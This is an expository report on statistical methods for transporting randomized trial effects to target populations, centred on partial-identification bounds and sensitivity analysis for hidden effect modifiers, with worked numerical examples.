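# Sensitivity analysis and partial-identification bounds for transported treatment effects

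## What is assumed when a trial's result is applied to another population?

A randomized controlled trial assigns a treatment by chance and compares the people who received it with those who did not, which gives an average effect for the participants. Doctors, governments and companies usually want to know what the treatment would do for their own patients, citizens or customers. Applying the trial's estimate to these other people, which statisticians call transporting the effect, requires assumptions that the trial alone cannot justify. Partial identification and sensitivity analysis are two groups of statistical methods for working out how far the transported estimate could be from the truth if those assumptions fail.

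Trials seldom recruit a cross-section of the people who will later get the treatment. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, cite cancer trials, which enrol too few African Americans even though their risk of many cancers is higher. According to *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, several past HIV trials had relatively few African-American and Hispanic women and few patients over 40. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, describe a technology company that tests a feature on enthusiasts who opt into beta programs and then releases it to everyone.

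A study has *internal validity* if its estimate is right, on average, for the population it sampled. It has *external validity* if the estimate is also right for some other population. Authors disagree about what to call the problem of extending a result to another population. Degtiar and Rose call it generalizability when the study population is part of the target population and transportability when it lies at least partly outside. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) bases the distinction on whether everyone in the target could have met the trial's entry criteria. The assumptions are nearly the same either way, so this report uses "transport" for both.

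### Potential outcomes and two averages

A person would have outcome $Y(1)$ with the treatment and outcome $Y(0)$ without it. These are the person's *potential outcomes*, and the effect of the treatment on that person is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Nobody ever sees both outcomes, as Huang (2022) points out in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, so individual effects stay unknown and researchers work with averages.

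Let $S=1$ mark the people in the trial and $S=0$ those in the *target population*, meaning the people, places or tasks to which someone wants to apply the result. The average effect in the trial and the *target effect* are

$$\tau_{\text{trial}} = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid S=1], \qquad \tau_{\text{target}} = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid S=0].$$

Here $E$ stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among those with". Papers abbreviate the target effect as TATE or PATE, and the trial's average effect as SATE.

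An *effect modifier*, which many papers call a "moderator", is a variable that the size of the treatment effect depends on. If the treatment had the same effect on everyone, the average effect would be the same in the trial and the target population, no matter whom the trial recruited. The averages differ when an effect modifier is more common in one population than in the other.

Suppose a treatment raises the success rate by 20 percentage points for people with a hidden trait and has no effect on anyone else. Without treatment, the success rate is 40% in both groups. The trait is present in 70% of trial participants but only 30% of the target population.

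| | Share with the trait | Success without treatment | Success with treatment | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 70% | 40% | 54% | 14 points |
| Target | 30% | 40% | 46% | 6 points |

The trial's result of 14 points is correct for its participants but more than double the effect in the target population.

### The transport assumption and overlap

Researchers have each trial participant's covariates $X$ (characteristics measured before treatment, such as age), assigned treatment $A$ and outcome $Y$. They often have only $X$ from the target population. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, searched the literature up to December 2024 and found 64 studies that transported an effect in a numerical application. Only 20 of them set out to answer a practical question rather than introduce a new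 method. In nine of those 20, the researchers had no treatment or outcome data from the target population.

Something has to fill in for the missing outcomes. The usual candidate is the *transport assumption*:

$$Y(a) \perp S \mid X \quad \text{for each treatment } a.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". The assumption is that, among people with the same measured covariates, those in the trial and those in the target have the same distribution of potential outcomes. For example, if the measured covariates are age, sex and high blood pressure, then 60-year-old women with high blood pressure must respond alike, on the whole, in both places. Names for this assumption include "selection ignorability" and "conditional exchangeability for study selection". Any failure of the assumption is called a *departure*.

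People with identical covariates can have different outcomes in the trial and the target population. The cause that most papers discuss is a hidden effect modifier. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lists two others. Routine care may deliver a different version of the treatment from the one in the trial protocol, and a person's outcome may depend on how many neighbours also get treated. Either would look the same in the data as a hidden modifier.

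Dahabreh and colleagues use a weaker form of the assumption, which requires only that the *average* potential outcomes match at each value of the covariates. Huang requires the effects $Y(1)-Y(0)$ to match, but not the outcomes themselves. The transported effect would therefore still hold if the target's success rate were higher by the same amount with and without treatment, but the researcher could no longer say what the success rate under each treatment would be. Whether the effects match also depends on the scale used to measure them. A treatment that multiplies everyone's success rate by 1.35 raises a 40% rate to 54%, a gain of 14 points, but raises a 20% rate to 27%, a gain of 7. When the effect is measured in points, whatever sets the baseline rate is therefore also an effect modifier.

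The second requirement is *overlap*:

$$\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that occurs in the target.}$$

Every kind of person in the target must have had some chance of being in the trial. A trial that excluded patients over 85 has no information about them, so a researcher who includes them in the target is relying on a model to extrapolate. Degtiar and Rose note that when a researcher transports a result from teaching hospitals to community clinics, hospital type cannot be one of the covariates because it separates the two groups completely. The researcher has to assume that, given the covariates in $X$, hospital type makes no difference.

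Researchers can at least partly check overlap by looking at how likely each kind of target person was to take part in the trial. They have no such check for the transport assumption with the usual data, and Dahabreh and colleagues call it "a strong and untestable assumption". Outcome data from the target population, if available, can help to evaluate it.

### Three estimators that rely on both

The two assumptions turn a quantity about the target into one that trial data can reveal:

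$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a)\mid S=0] &= E\big[\,E[Y(a)\mid X,S=0]\;\big|\;S=0\,\big]\\
&= E\big[\,E[Y(a)\mid X,S=1]\;\big|\;S=0\,\big]\\
&= E\big[\,E[Y\mid X,S=1,A=a]\;\big|\;S=0\,\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line groups people in the target population by their covariates and averages over the groups. The second replaces each target group with the trial group that has the same covariates. The transport assumption justifies this replacement, and overlap guarantees that such a trial group exists. The third line uses the participants who got treatment $a$ to represent everyone in their trial group, which randomization justifies. Doing this for both treatments and subtracting gives the target effect.

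Dahabreh and colleagues set out three ways to compute the last line from a sample. *Outcome modelling* fits a regression $\hat g_a(X)$ that predicts the outcome under treatment $a$ in the trial, then averages its predictions over the $m$ people in the target sample:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{OM}}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,S_i=0} \hat g_a(X_i).$$

*Reweighting* models who takes part. Let $\hat p(X)$ be the estimated probability of being in the trial and $\hat e_a(X)$ the probability of getting treatment $a$ there. Each participant then counts in proportion to how much more common people like them are in the target:

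$$\hat\mu_{\text{W}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i=1,A_i=a} \hat w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,S_i=1,A_i=a} \hat w_i}, \qquad \hat w_i = \frac{1-\hat p(X_i)}{\hat p(X_i)\,\hat e_a(X_i)}.$$

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the outcome model's answer and corrects it by the weighted average of the model's errors in the trial:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}(a) = \hat\mu_{\text{OM}}(a) + \frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i=1,A_i=a} \hat w_i\,\{Y_i-\hat g_a(X_i)\}}{\sum_{i:\,S_i=1,A_i=a} \hat w_i}.$$

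It gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct, hence the name.

Suppose someone had measured the trait in the example. The outcome model would predict 60% success for treated people with the trait and 40% for the others. In a target population where 30% have the trait, the average is 46%, and subtracting the 40% success rate without treatment gives the correct effect of 6 points. Reweighting also gives 46%, by counting each participant with the trait 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 times and each of the others 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 times. If the outcome model instead ignores the trait, it predicts 54% for every treated person. Actual success is then 6 points higher than predicted for people with the trait and 14 points lower for the others. With correct weights, these errors average 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 14 = −8 points, so the doubly robust estimator corrects 54% to 46%.

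If the trait is missing from the data, none of the three methods can adjust for it. The weights no longer depend on it, the outcome model can only predict 54%, and all three methods return 14 points. Double robustness protects against getting one of the two models wrong, but not against leaving a variable out of both.

Dahabreh and colleagues tested the estimators in simulations where, in every scenario, the analyst had measured all the relevant covariates and specified the models correctly. In one set of scenarios, a single covariate strongly influenced both who joined the trial and how large the effect was, and the average effect across the whole cohort was 1. The trial's own estimate overshot the target effect by between 0.66 and 0.89, depending on the sample sizes. The outcome model and the doubly robust estimators were off by less than 0.003. Weighting was much noisier. With 200 trial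 participants in a cohort of 2,000, its variance was 1.13, compared with about 0.08 for the outcome model and 0.15 for the doubly robust estimator given above.

Real applications offer no such guarantee. The same paper reanalyses the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, in which 780 of 2,099 eligible heart patients agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery plus drugs or drugs alone, while 1,319 declined. In the trial, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.7 points lower to 2.7 points higher. When the result was transported to the patients who had declined, the estimated reduction was between 1.3 and 1.9 points depending on the estimator, and these intervals also included zero. The close agreement between estimators suggests that the choice of model hardly matters here, but it is not evidence for the transport assumption, which they all share.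 If the patients who declined differed in some unrecorded way that changes the effect of surgery, all the transported estimates would be off in the same direction.

### Why randomization does not help

Random assignment makes the treated and control groups within a trial alike, even in hidden variables. If about 70% of the participants have a hidden trait, about 70% of each group will have it, so the trait cannot distort the comparison between them. But random assignment happens after people have entered the trial, so it has no influence on who the participants are.

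Confounding is a different problem. A confounder makes treated and untreated people differ within one population. For example, general fitness might raise anyone's success rate by 20 points, with or without the treatment. If 70% of the treated and 30% of the untreated are fit in a study without randomization, the treated will succeed 8 points more often even when the treatment does nothing. Randomization removes that bias. If fitness is more common in the trial than in the target, the difference in points stays the same, because fitness raises success equally in both arms. The hidden trait in the running example, by contrast, doesn't bias the comparison inside the trial but does bias the result when it is applied to the target.

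Asiaee and colleagues illustrate this with a blood-pressure drug whose metabolism depends on an unrecorded gene variant. If about 15% of trial participants and about 25% of the target population carry the variant, the transported effect can be wrong even though treatment was randomly assigned. Some of the literature blurs the distinction between this problem and confounding. Huang, for example, uses "confounder" for a variable missing from the set that would make the transport assumption true, because the two problems have similar causal structures and many of the same tools apply to both.

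### Sampling error and identification error

Suppose the trial in the example had 100 people in each arm and found an effect of exactly 14 points. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 28, which happens to include the target effect of 6. With 5,000 people in each arm, the estimate would be more precise, but the interval would run from about 12 to 16 and exclude the target effect.

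Asiaee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a hidden effect modifier. As the trial grew from 200 to 5,000 participants, the share of standard intervals for the transported effect that contained the true value fell from roughly 50% to under 10%.

Applying a trial's result to another population involves two kinds of error. *Sampling error* comes from observing only some of the people who could have been observed, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Identification error* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. The distinction goes back to *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In a passage quoted in Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Koopmans supposes that the researcher already knows the probability distribution behind the observations, and asks what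 still could not be inferred. Manski adds that such a problem can be solved with stronger assumptions or different data, but not with more data of the same kind. Missing outcomes are the standard example. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that enlarging a sample also adds more missing data. The transport problem is the extreme case, since every person added to the target sample has no observed outcome.

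In the running example, the data are consistent with several target effects. If there is no hidden trait and the treatment raises everyone's chance of success by 14 points, the target effect is 14 points. If the trait exists, the effect is 6 points when 30% of the target population has it and 18 points when 90% does. In all three cases, an infinitely large trial would find success rates of 54% with treatment and 40% without, and the target sample would show the same covariates, so no analysis of those data can tell the cases apart.

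### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

One response is to compute the *identified set* instead of a single number. This set contains all values of the target effect that fit the stated assumptions and the data, and that even unlimited data could not rule out. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) defines it as the values implied by the data-generating processes that the model allows and that would produce the observed data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) criticises the older habit of treating identification as all or nothing, where a researcher either learns a quantity exactly or learns nothing of value. The transport assumption shrinks the identified set to a point. With no assumption linking trial and target, only the limits of the outcome scale restrict the effect, which gives the worst-case bounds.

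In an intermediate case, suppose an analyst is sure that the treatment adds 20 points for people with the trait and nothing for others, and that between 30% and 90% of the target population have the trait. The average effect in the target then lies between 6 and 18 points. These are *sharp bounds*, the narrowest that the data and assumptions justify. An interval from 0 to 20 would also be correct, but wider than necessary.

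In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst instead starts with the transport assumption, relaxes it step by step, and checks how the conclusion changes. In the example, the target effect falls from 14 points to 10 if only half the target has the trait, and reaches zero only if nobody does. If side effects make the treatment worthwhile only above 10 points, the recommendation holds until the share of people with the trait is 20 percentage points lower in the target than in the trial. That difference is the *tipping point*, the smallest departure from the assumption at which the conclusion, usually the sign of the effect, is no longer guaranteed.

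Much recent work combines the two approaches. The analyst sets a *sensitivity parameter*, which is the largest departure to allow, and computes the bounds for each setting. Here the parameter could be the largest difference in the trait's frequency between trial and target. If no difference is allowed, the estimated effect is 14 points, and if the difference can be up to 20 percentage points, the effect can be anywhere from 10 to 18. The interval doesn't include the true value of 6 until the analyst allows a difference of 40 percentage points, and the trial's data would have given no reason to allow one that large.

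## What can be said without assuming that trial and target respond alike?

An analyst who doesn't trust the transport assumption can still work out which target effects are possible. The analyst finds every value of the target effect that fits the data, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each one shrinks the set. This approach comes largely from the economist Charles Manski.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, calls a quantity *point-identified* if knowledge of the population, combined with the assumptions, determines it exactly. The transport assumption and overlap make the target effect point-identified. Without them, it is usually only partially identified. Partial identification became widespread in econometrics from the 1990s and reached epidemiology more recently. Researchers have used it to study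 trials with missing patient outcomes, diagnostic tests, and kidney transplants with incomplete information about how well donor and recipient match.

The reason for working in this order is credibility. With the data held fixed, stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, and strong enough assumptions can give certainty. But stronger assumptions also make the inference less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. It is a reminder, more than a theorem, that every extra assumption could be wrong. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* adds that better data can ease the dilemma without removing it, and links this idea to the interest in randomized experiments. Random assignment doesn't help with people outside the trial, so the analyst still has to choose assumptions about them.

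### Worst-case bounds for a success rate

When the outcome is success or failure, the target effect is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\tau_{\text{target}} = \Pr(Y(1)=1\mid S=0) - \Pr(Y(0)=1\mid S=0).$$

If the analyst has no outcomes from the target and assumes no link between target and trial, each probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The effect can therefore be anywhere from −100 percentage points, if everyone in the target would succeed without the treatment and fail with it, to +100, if the reverse is true. This calculation doesn't use the trial's success rates of 54% and 40%, so a larger trial would give the same bounds.

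Now suppose that nobody in the target gets the treatment yet, and a survey there finds a success rate of 40%. That is the success rate without treatment. The success rate with treatment could still be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect lies between −40 and +60 percentage points. The survey halves the width of the bounds, from 200 points to 100.

Sometimes part of the target population already uses the treatment. Yoo, in *ECI 5b. Partial Identification*, a set of university lecture notes, splits the average effect into observed and unobserved parts. If a share $\pi$ of the target takes the treatment, then within the target

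$$
\begin{aligned}
\tau_{\text{target}} ={}& \pi\,E[Y\mid A=1] + (1-\pi)\,E[Y(1)\mid A=0]\\
&- \pi\,E[Y(0)\mid A=1] - (1-\pi)\,E[Y\mid A=0].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first and last terms can be estimated from the data. The middle two are unobserved averages, such as how the untreated would have done with the treatment. Setting each of these to its lowest or highest possible value gives the bounds. For example, if half the target population takes the treatment and 70% of them succeed, compared with 40% of the others, the effect on the success rate is between −35 and +65 percentage points.

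For an effect on a success rate, these bounds are always exactly 100 percentage points wide and always include zero. They include zero because data on who took the treatment and how they fared can't rule out that it has no effect on anyone. Each person's missing outcome would then be the same as the observed one, and any difference between the treated and untreated would come from differences in the kinds of people in each group.

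### Assuming that the treatment harms nobody

A common next step is to assume *monotonicity*, meaning that the treatment can only change outcomes in one direction. If the treatment never turns a success into a failure, the target effect can't be negative, and the bounds of −40 to +60 narrow to 0 to +60.

Assuming that the treatment harms no one removes all the negative values, but the data alone don't rule them out. The assumption is stronger than it may sound because it applies to every individual, not only to the average. The trial's 14-point gain would arise if the treatment helped 14% of participants and harmed none, or if it helped 34% and harmed 20%. A trial can refute the assumption if some group does worse on average with the treatment, but it can't confirm it, because no one can observe the same person's outcomes both with and without the treatment.

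Neither step so far uses the trial's results. One way to use them is to assume that people in the target would do no better on the treatment than the trial's participants did. That might be reasonable if the trial recruited enthusiasts, as when a technology company tests a feature on beta users. Under this assumption, at most 54% of the target would succeed with the treatment, so the effect is at most 14 points.

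| What the analyst knows or assumes | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is success or failure | −100 | +100 |
| The target's untreated success rate is 40% | −40 | +60 |
| In addition, the treatment harms nobody | 0 | +60 |
| In addition, treated people in the target do no better than in the trial | 0 | +14 |
| The transport assumption holds | +14 | +14 |

In the running example, the true effect is 6 points because the hidden trait is rarer in the target than in the trial. The bounds in every row except the last contain this value.

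### When the trial leaves out part of the target

Overlap fails if some people in the target had no chance of being in the trial. Suppose a trial excluded patients over 85, who make up 20% of the target, and suppose the transported effect of 14 points is correct for the other 80%. If $p$ is the share of the target that the trial doesn't cover, then

$$\tau_{\text{target}} = (1-p)\,\tau_{\text{covered}} + p\,\tau_{\text{uncovered}}.$$

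An analyst who knows nothing about the older patients has to allow any effect on them from −100 to +100 points. The average effect in the target then lies between 0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 100 = −8.8 points and 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 100 = 31.2 points. With a 14-point effect among the covered patients, these bounds guarantee an average benefit only if the trial left out less than about 12% of the target.

Data on untreated outcomes narrow the bounds considerably. If hospital records show that 40% of patients over 85 recover without the treatment, its effect on them is between −40 and +60 percentage points, and the target effect is between 3.2 and 23.2 points. Both limits are above zero, so the treatment must help on average in the target population, even though no patient over 85 has ever received it.

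Overlap on age is easy to check, but overlap can also fail on a characteristic that nobody measured. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) gives the example of a cash grant programme in Northern Uganda. In 2008 the government invited proposals for starting a business or getting vocational training, and chose at random among the applications that passed a screening. Everyone in the trial had therefore been motivated enough to apply. Measuring motivation in the rest of the region wouldn't solve the problem, because the trial has no unmotivated participants to represent the unmotivated people elsewhere. Researchers often respond by dropping people unlike anyone in the trial from the target, but the estimate then applies to a different population.

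Huang keeps the full target and asks how different the uncovered people would have to be. Worst-case bounds can do this too, but Huang considers them too wide to be useful when the trial leaves out many people. The alternative starts from the fact that the bias equals $p$ times the difference in average effect between covered and uncovered people. If individual effects are equally spread out in the two groups, the size of the bias is

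$$|\text{bias}| = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual effects among covered people, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in effects across the target that depends on whether a person is covered. Individual effects cannot be observed, so Huang uses the largest $\sigma$ consistent with the trial's outcomes.

The trial found that grants added 337 hours of vocational training. Reweighting the participants to match the rest of Northern Uganda on characteristics such as age, gender, education and assets reduced this to 207 hours. The gain in earnings fell from 14,000 to 7,220 Ugandan shillings. Huang then computes a robustness value, the number that $p$ and $R^2$ would both have to reach for the target effect to be zero. It is 0.37 for training and 0.18 for earnings. If the trial left out only 20% of the target, the formula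 implies that an $R^2$ of about 0.58 would also reduce the training effect to zero.

The value of 0.37 arguably makes the training result look more fragile than it is. To cancel a gain of 207 hours among the other 63%, the uncovered people would have to lose about 350 hours each, on average. Training hours cannot be negative, so they would need to average at least 350 hours without a grant. The trial's control group did only around 40. If the uncovered people also did 40 hours without a grant, the average effect would stay positive even in the worst case until they made up about 84% of the target. A bound that uses the outcome's natural limits can be more informative than a formula that ignores them. The earnings result, by contrast, is weak simply because its standard error is about as large as the estimate.

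Huang also warns against concluding that a result is robust because the trial's participants all respond alike. Such a trial has a small $\sigma$, so the formula gives a small bias for any given $p$ and $R^2$. But if effects vary widely in the target, the trial has missed that variation, and the true $p$ and $R^2$ are higher.

### Using untreated outcomes to compare the two populations

The target's untreated outcomes, which only set the baseline in the worst-case bounds, can also indicate how much the two populations differ. An older method by Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer tests whether untreated people with the same covariates have the same outcomes in the trial and the target. If the test finds a difference, the researcher concludes that the trial is uninformative about the target. Otherwise, the researcher transports the result as if the populations matched perfectly. A small trial will pass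 this test even when the populations differ a lot, and almost any pair of populations will fail it with enough data.

Gechter (2015), in *Generalizing the Results from Social Experiments*, replaces the test with bounds that widen as the untreated outcomes in the trial and target diverge. His example is an invented programme that pays parents to enrol their children in school. In the trial, it raised enrolment from one third to two thirds. In the target, half the children are enrolled without it.

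Let $q$ be the share of children who stay enrolled under the programme, among those who would have enrolled anyway. Let $r$ be the share who enrol under the programme among those who would otherwise be out of school. The trial's results require $\tfrac13 q + \tfrac23 r = \tfrac23$, so $r = 1 - q/2$. If the same $q$ and $r$ apply in the target, the effect there is

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 r - \tfrac12 = \tfrac{q}{4}.$$

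If the programme drives no child out of school, $q$ is 1 and the effect is 25 points. If it drives out every child who would have enrolled without it, $q$ and the effect are both 0. The second case is hard to believe, but the programme could drive some children out. Gechter cites research showing that such programmes can make child labour scarcer and raise children's wages, which might lead some families to send a child to work.

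It seems safe to assume that children who would have enrolled anyway are at least as likely to enrol under the programme as those who would not have. Under this assumption, $q$ is at least two thirds and the effect is between 17 and 25 points, whereas the worst-case bounds run from −50 to +50. The trial's effect of 33 points lies outside Gechter's bounds because the target has fewer children out of school for the programme to bring in.

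For outcomes with more than two values, such as test scores, there are many ways to pair untreated outcomes with treated ones. Write $P_{\text{trial}}(y_j,y_k)$ for the share of trial participants who would score $y_j$ untreated and $y_k$ treated. Each choice of these shares that agrees with both arms of the trial gives a prediction for the target:

$$E[Y(1)\mid S=0] = \sum_{j,k} y_k\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(y_j)}{P_{\text{trial}}(y_j)}\,P_{\text{trial}}(y_j,y_k).$$

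The fraction reweights people by their untreated outcome. For each group of people with the same covariates, a computer searches all the permitted pairings of treated and untreated outcomes for the lowest and highest prediction. The analyst narrows the search by setting a minimum *rank correlation* between the two outcomes. If the correlation is 1, the treatment keeps people in the same order as far as possible, so the best student without it would still be the best with it, and the bounds shrink to a point.

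Gechter tested the method on a remedial teaching programme that one organisation ran in two Indian cities. Randomized trials had measured its effect in both, so he could use each city's results to predict the effect in the other. The programme raised pupils' mathematics attainment by 0.162 grade levels in Vadodara and 0.059 in Mumbai. The control groups also clearly differed. Among control pupils who entered third grade at level zero, 73% in Mumbai were still there at the end of the year, compared with 52% in Vadodara. The older test would therefore have ruled out the trial. Reweighting Mumbai's results by pupils' starting levels predicted an effect for Vadodara that was 0.081 grade levels too low, an error of half the measured effect.

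| Minimum rank correlation | Predicted for Vadodara (measured: 0.162) | Predicted for Mumbai (measured: 0.059) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.145 to 0.366 | −0.063 to 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 to 0.287 | 0.006 to 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.089 to 0.165 |

The prediction for Mumbai stays an interval even at a correlation of 1 because overlap fails. Some pupils in Mumbai started at level three and none in Vadodara did, so Gechter used the worst and best possible scores as bounds for those pupils.

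With a minimum correlation of 0.5 or 0.9, the bounds contain the measured effect in both directions. With a minimum of 1, they miss it in both directions, although the 95% confidence intervals still include it. *Generalizing the Results from Social Experiments* (Gechter, 2024), the journal version, also reports that the bounds recovered one location's effect from the other's trial when the benchmark method could not. These results are encouraging, but they come from one programme in two cities. After allowing for sampling error, the Mumbai data rule out a zero effect in Vadodara only if the correlation is above 0.925, and no data can check that correlation because the two outcomes are never observed together.

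The 2015 paper also covers cash transfers to very small businesses. A trial with 207 business owners in León, Mexico, found that a transfer raised monthly profits by about 40% of its value. Gechter used the trial results to predict returns for similar owners in a 2012 national survey. With a minimum correlation of 0.9, the predicted return was between 8% and 35% of the transfer per month, and the confidence intervals included zero at every correlation he tried. The older test showed no significant difference between the control group and the survey. Relying on that test would have led to a narrower confidence interval for all of urban Mexico than for the trial itself.

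Gechter's method can also miss the true effect, because it assumes that if untreated outcomes are the same in both places, treated outcomes are too. In the running example, the untreated success rate is 40% in both the trial and the target, because the hidden trait matters only for people who get the treatment. The bounds would therefore collapse to 14 points whatever correlation the analyst chose, but the true effect is 6. Similar untreated outcomes are reassuring only about traits that affect people without the treatment.

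### Covariates recorded only in the target

A hospital often knows characteristics of its patients that the original trial did not record, and wants to know the treatment effect for patients with one of them. *Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation* (Yamin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on this effect. The bounds use the fact that the subgroup effects must average out to the effect in the whole group, which can be learned from the trial.

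Let $\tau(x)$ be the trial's average effect for people with covariates $x$, and let $\nu$ be the share of those people who have the new characteristic. For a success rate, the effect on people with the characteristic is between

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tau(x)-(1-\nu)}{\nu},\,-1\right\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left\{\frac{\tau(x)+(1-\nu)}{\nu},\,1\right\}.$$

If the average effect is 14 points and 90% of patients have the characteristic, the effect on them is between 4.4 and 26.7 points. For the other 10%, it could be anything from −100 to +100. With a 14-point average, the bounds exclude zero only for a subgroup that makes up more than 86% of the patients, so they are most useful when the recorded covariates nearly determine whether a patient has the characteristic.

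To get narrower bounds, Yamin and colleagues let the analyst limit how far any subgroup's effect may differ from the average. With a limit of 10 points, every subgroup's effect is between 4 and 24. The averaging rule then narrows the range for the 90% group to between 12.9 and 15.1, because the small group has little weight in the average.

In a simulation, ordinary 95% confidence intervals that ignored the new covariates contained only 43.7% of the true subgroup effects. The bounds contained about 98% when the limit was set at or near its true value. Yamin and colleagues also used a real trial of gargling with liquorice before surgery to reduce throat pain. They hid whether patients coughed after their breathing tube was removed, then treated this as a newly available covariate. The bounds contained about 95% of the estimated subgroup effects, against 50% for the ordinary intervals. Coughing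 is an odd choice of covariate because it happened after the gargling, so a doctor could not use it to decide who should gargle. The original trial was also partly about whether liquorice prevents coughing.

This method doesn't protect against the hidden trait in the running example. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded covariates, the new characteristic is equally common in the trial and the target. That assumption is false if the trait is present in 70% of the trial and 30% of the target. The method also assumes that people who match on both the recorded covariates and the new characteristic have the same average effect in both places. Together, these assumptions imply that the average effects match at each value of the recorded covariates, which is enough to transport the overall effect. Only the way that effect divides among subgroups remains uncertain.

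### Are bounds that include zero worth reporting?

Many researchers object that bounds like these rarely show whether a treatment helps. Worst-case bounds for a whole population never do, because by construction they always include zero. They also don't depend on what the trial found, so a doctor who took them as a full account of the evidence would have no reason to read about trials done elsewhere. With an untreated success rate of 40% in the target, the bounds are −40 to +60 percentage points whether the treatment cured nearly everyone in the trial or nobody.

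Manski argues that stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions. An analyst who reports 14 points has the same data as one who reports −40 to +60, but has added an assumption. The 14-point estimate isn't credible unless that assumption is. Wide bounds are also useful in practice because people who disagree about the transport assumption can still agree on what follows without it.

The Law of Decreasing Credibility is a good reply to anyone who prefers a single number just because it is precise, but it is less help in choosing between assumptions. It can rank two sets of assumptions when one contains the other, but neither "the treatment harms nobody" nor "treated patients here do no better than in the trial" contains the other, and judging which is more believable requires knowledge of the treatment and the patients. When the bounds include zero, a doctor also needs a decision rule to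 choose whether to prescribe.

The objection is strongest against stopping at the worst case, which Manski's approach does not require. Asiaee and colleagues place the transport assumption at one end of a scale and the worst-case bounds, which set no limit on departures from that assumption, at the other. In the running example, an analyst who knows the untreated success rate of 40% might allow the treated success rate in the target to differ from the trial's 54% by up to 10 points. The effect would then be between 4 and 24 points, which includes the true value of 6. Under any limit below 14 points, the effect would still be certain to be a benefit.

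## How much bias would a hidden difference between trial and target cause?

An analyst who lets the treated success rate differ by up to 10 percentage points between trial and target has to explain why 10 is enough. This is easier with a particular cause in mind, and the cause researchers have studied most is a hidden effect modifier. The bias it causes is its strength (how much it changes the treatment effect) multiplied by its imbalance (how much its distribution differs between trial and target among people with the same recorded covariates).

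### Strength times imbalance

Let $U$ be the hidden modifier. In the running example, $U$ is 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else. Asiaee and colleagues assume that the transport assumption would hold if analysts could add $U$ to the recorded covariates $X$. They also assume that the average outcome under each treatment changes in a straight line with $U$:

$$E[Y(a)\mid X,U] = m_a(X) + \eta_a(X)\,U.$$

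Subtracting the untreated average from the treated one gives the average effect for people with particular values of $X$ and $U$:

$$\tau(X,U) = \tau_0(X) + \beta(X)\,U, \qquad \tau_0 = m_1 - m_0, \quad \beta = \eta_1 - \eta_0.$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength, meaning the change in the treatment effect when $U$ rises by one unit. Nobody recorded $U$, so the trial shows only the average effect among participants who share the same $X$. That average, and its counterpart in the target, are

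$$
\begin{aligned}
\tau_{\text{trial}}(X) &= \tau_0(X) + \beta(X)\,E[U\mid X,S=1],\\
\tau_{\text{target}}(X) &= \tau_0(X) + \beta(X)\,E[U\mid X,S=0].
\end{aligned}
$$

The two lines differ only in the average of $U$. Subtracting the second from the first, and then averaging over the target's covariates, gives the bias of the transported effect:

$$\text{bias} = E\big[\beta(X)\,\Delta(X)\;\big|\;S=0\big], \qquad \Delta(X) = E[U\mid X,S=1] - E[U\mid X,S=0].$$

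If the strength $\beta$ is the same for everyone, the bias is $\beta$ times the average imbalance. In the running example, the trait adds 20 points to the effect, and 70% of the trial and 30% of the target have it. The bias is 20 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 8 points, the difference between the transported effect of 14 and the true effect of 6.

Only the imbalance that remains after adjustment causes bias. Suppose that 90% of young people and 10% of old people have the trait, in both the trial and the target, and that young people make up 75% of the trial and 25% of the target. The trait's overall shares are still 70% in the trial and 30% in the target. An analyst who adjusts for age finds an effect of 18 points among the young and 2 among the old. Weighting these by the target's age shares gives 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 2 = 6 points, which is the correct answer. The unrecorded trait causes no bias because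 age accounts for the whole difference in how common it is.

When a hidden trait changes the treatment effect more in some groups than in others, multiplying the average change by the average imbalance between trial and target can give the wrong bias. Suppose half the target is young, and the trait adds 40 points to the effect among the young and nothing among the old. If the trait is 20 percentage points more common in the trial than in the target among the young, and 20 points less common among the old, the average imbalance is zero, but the bias is 0.5 × 40 × 0.2 = 4 points.

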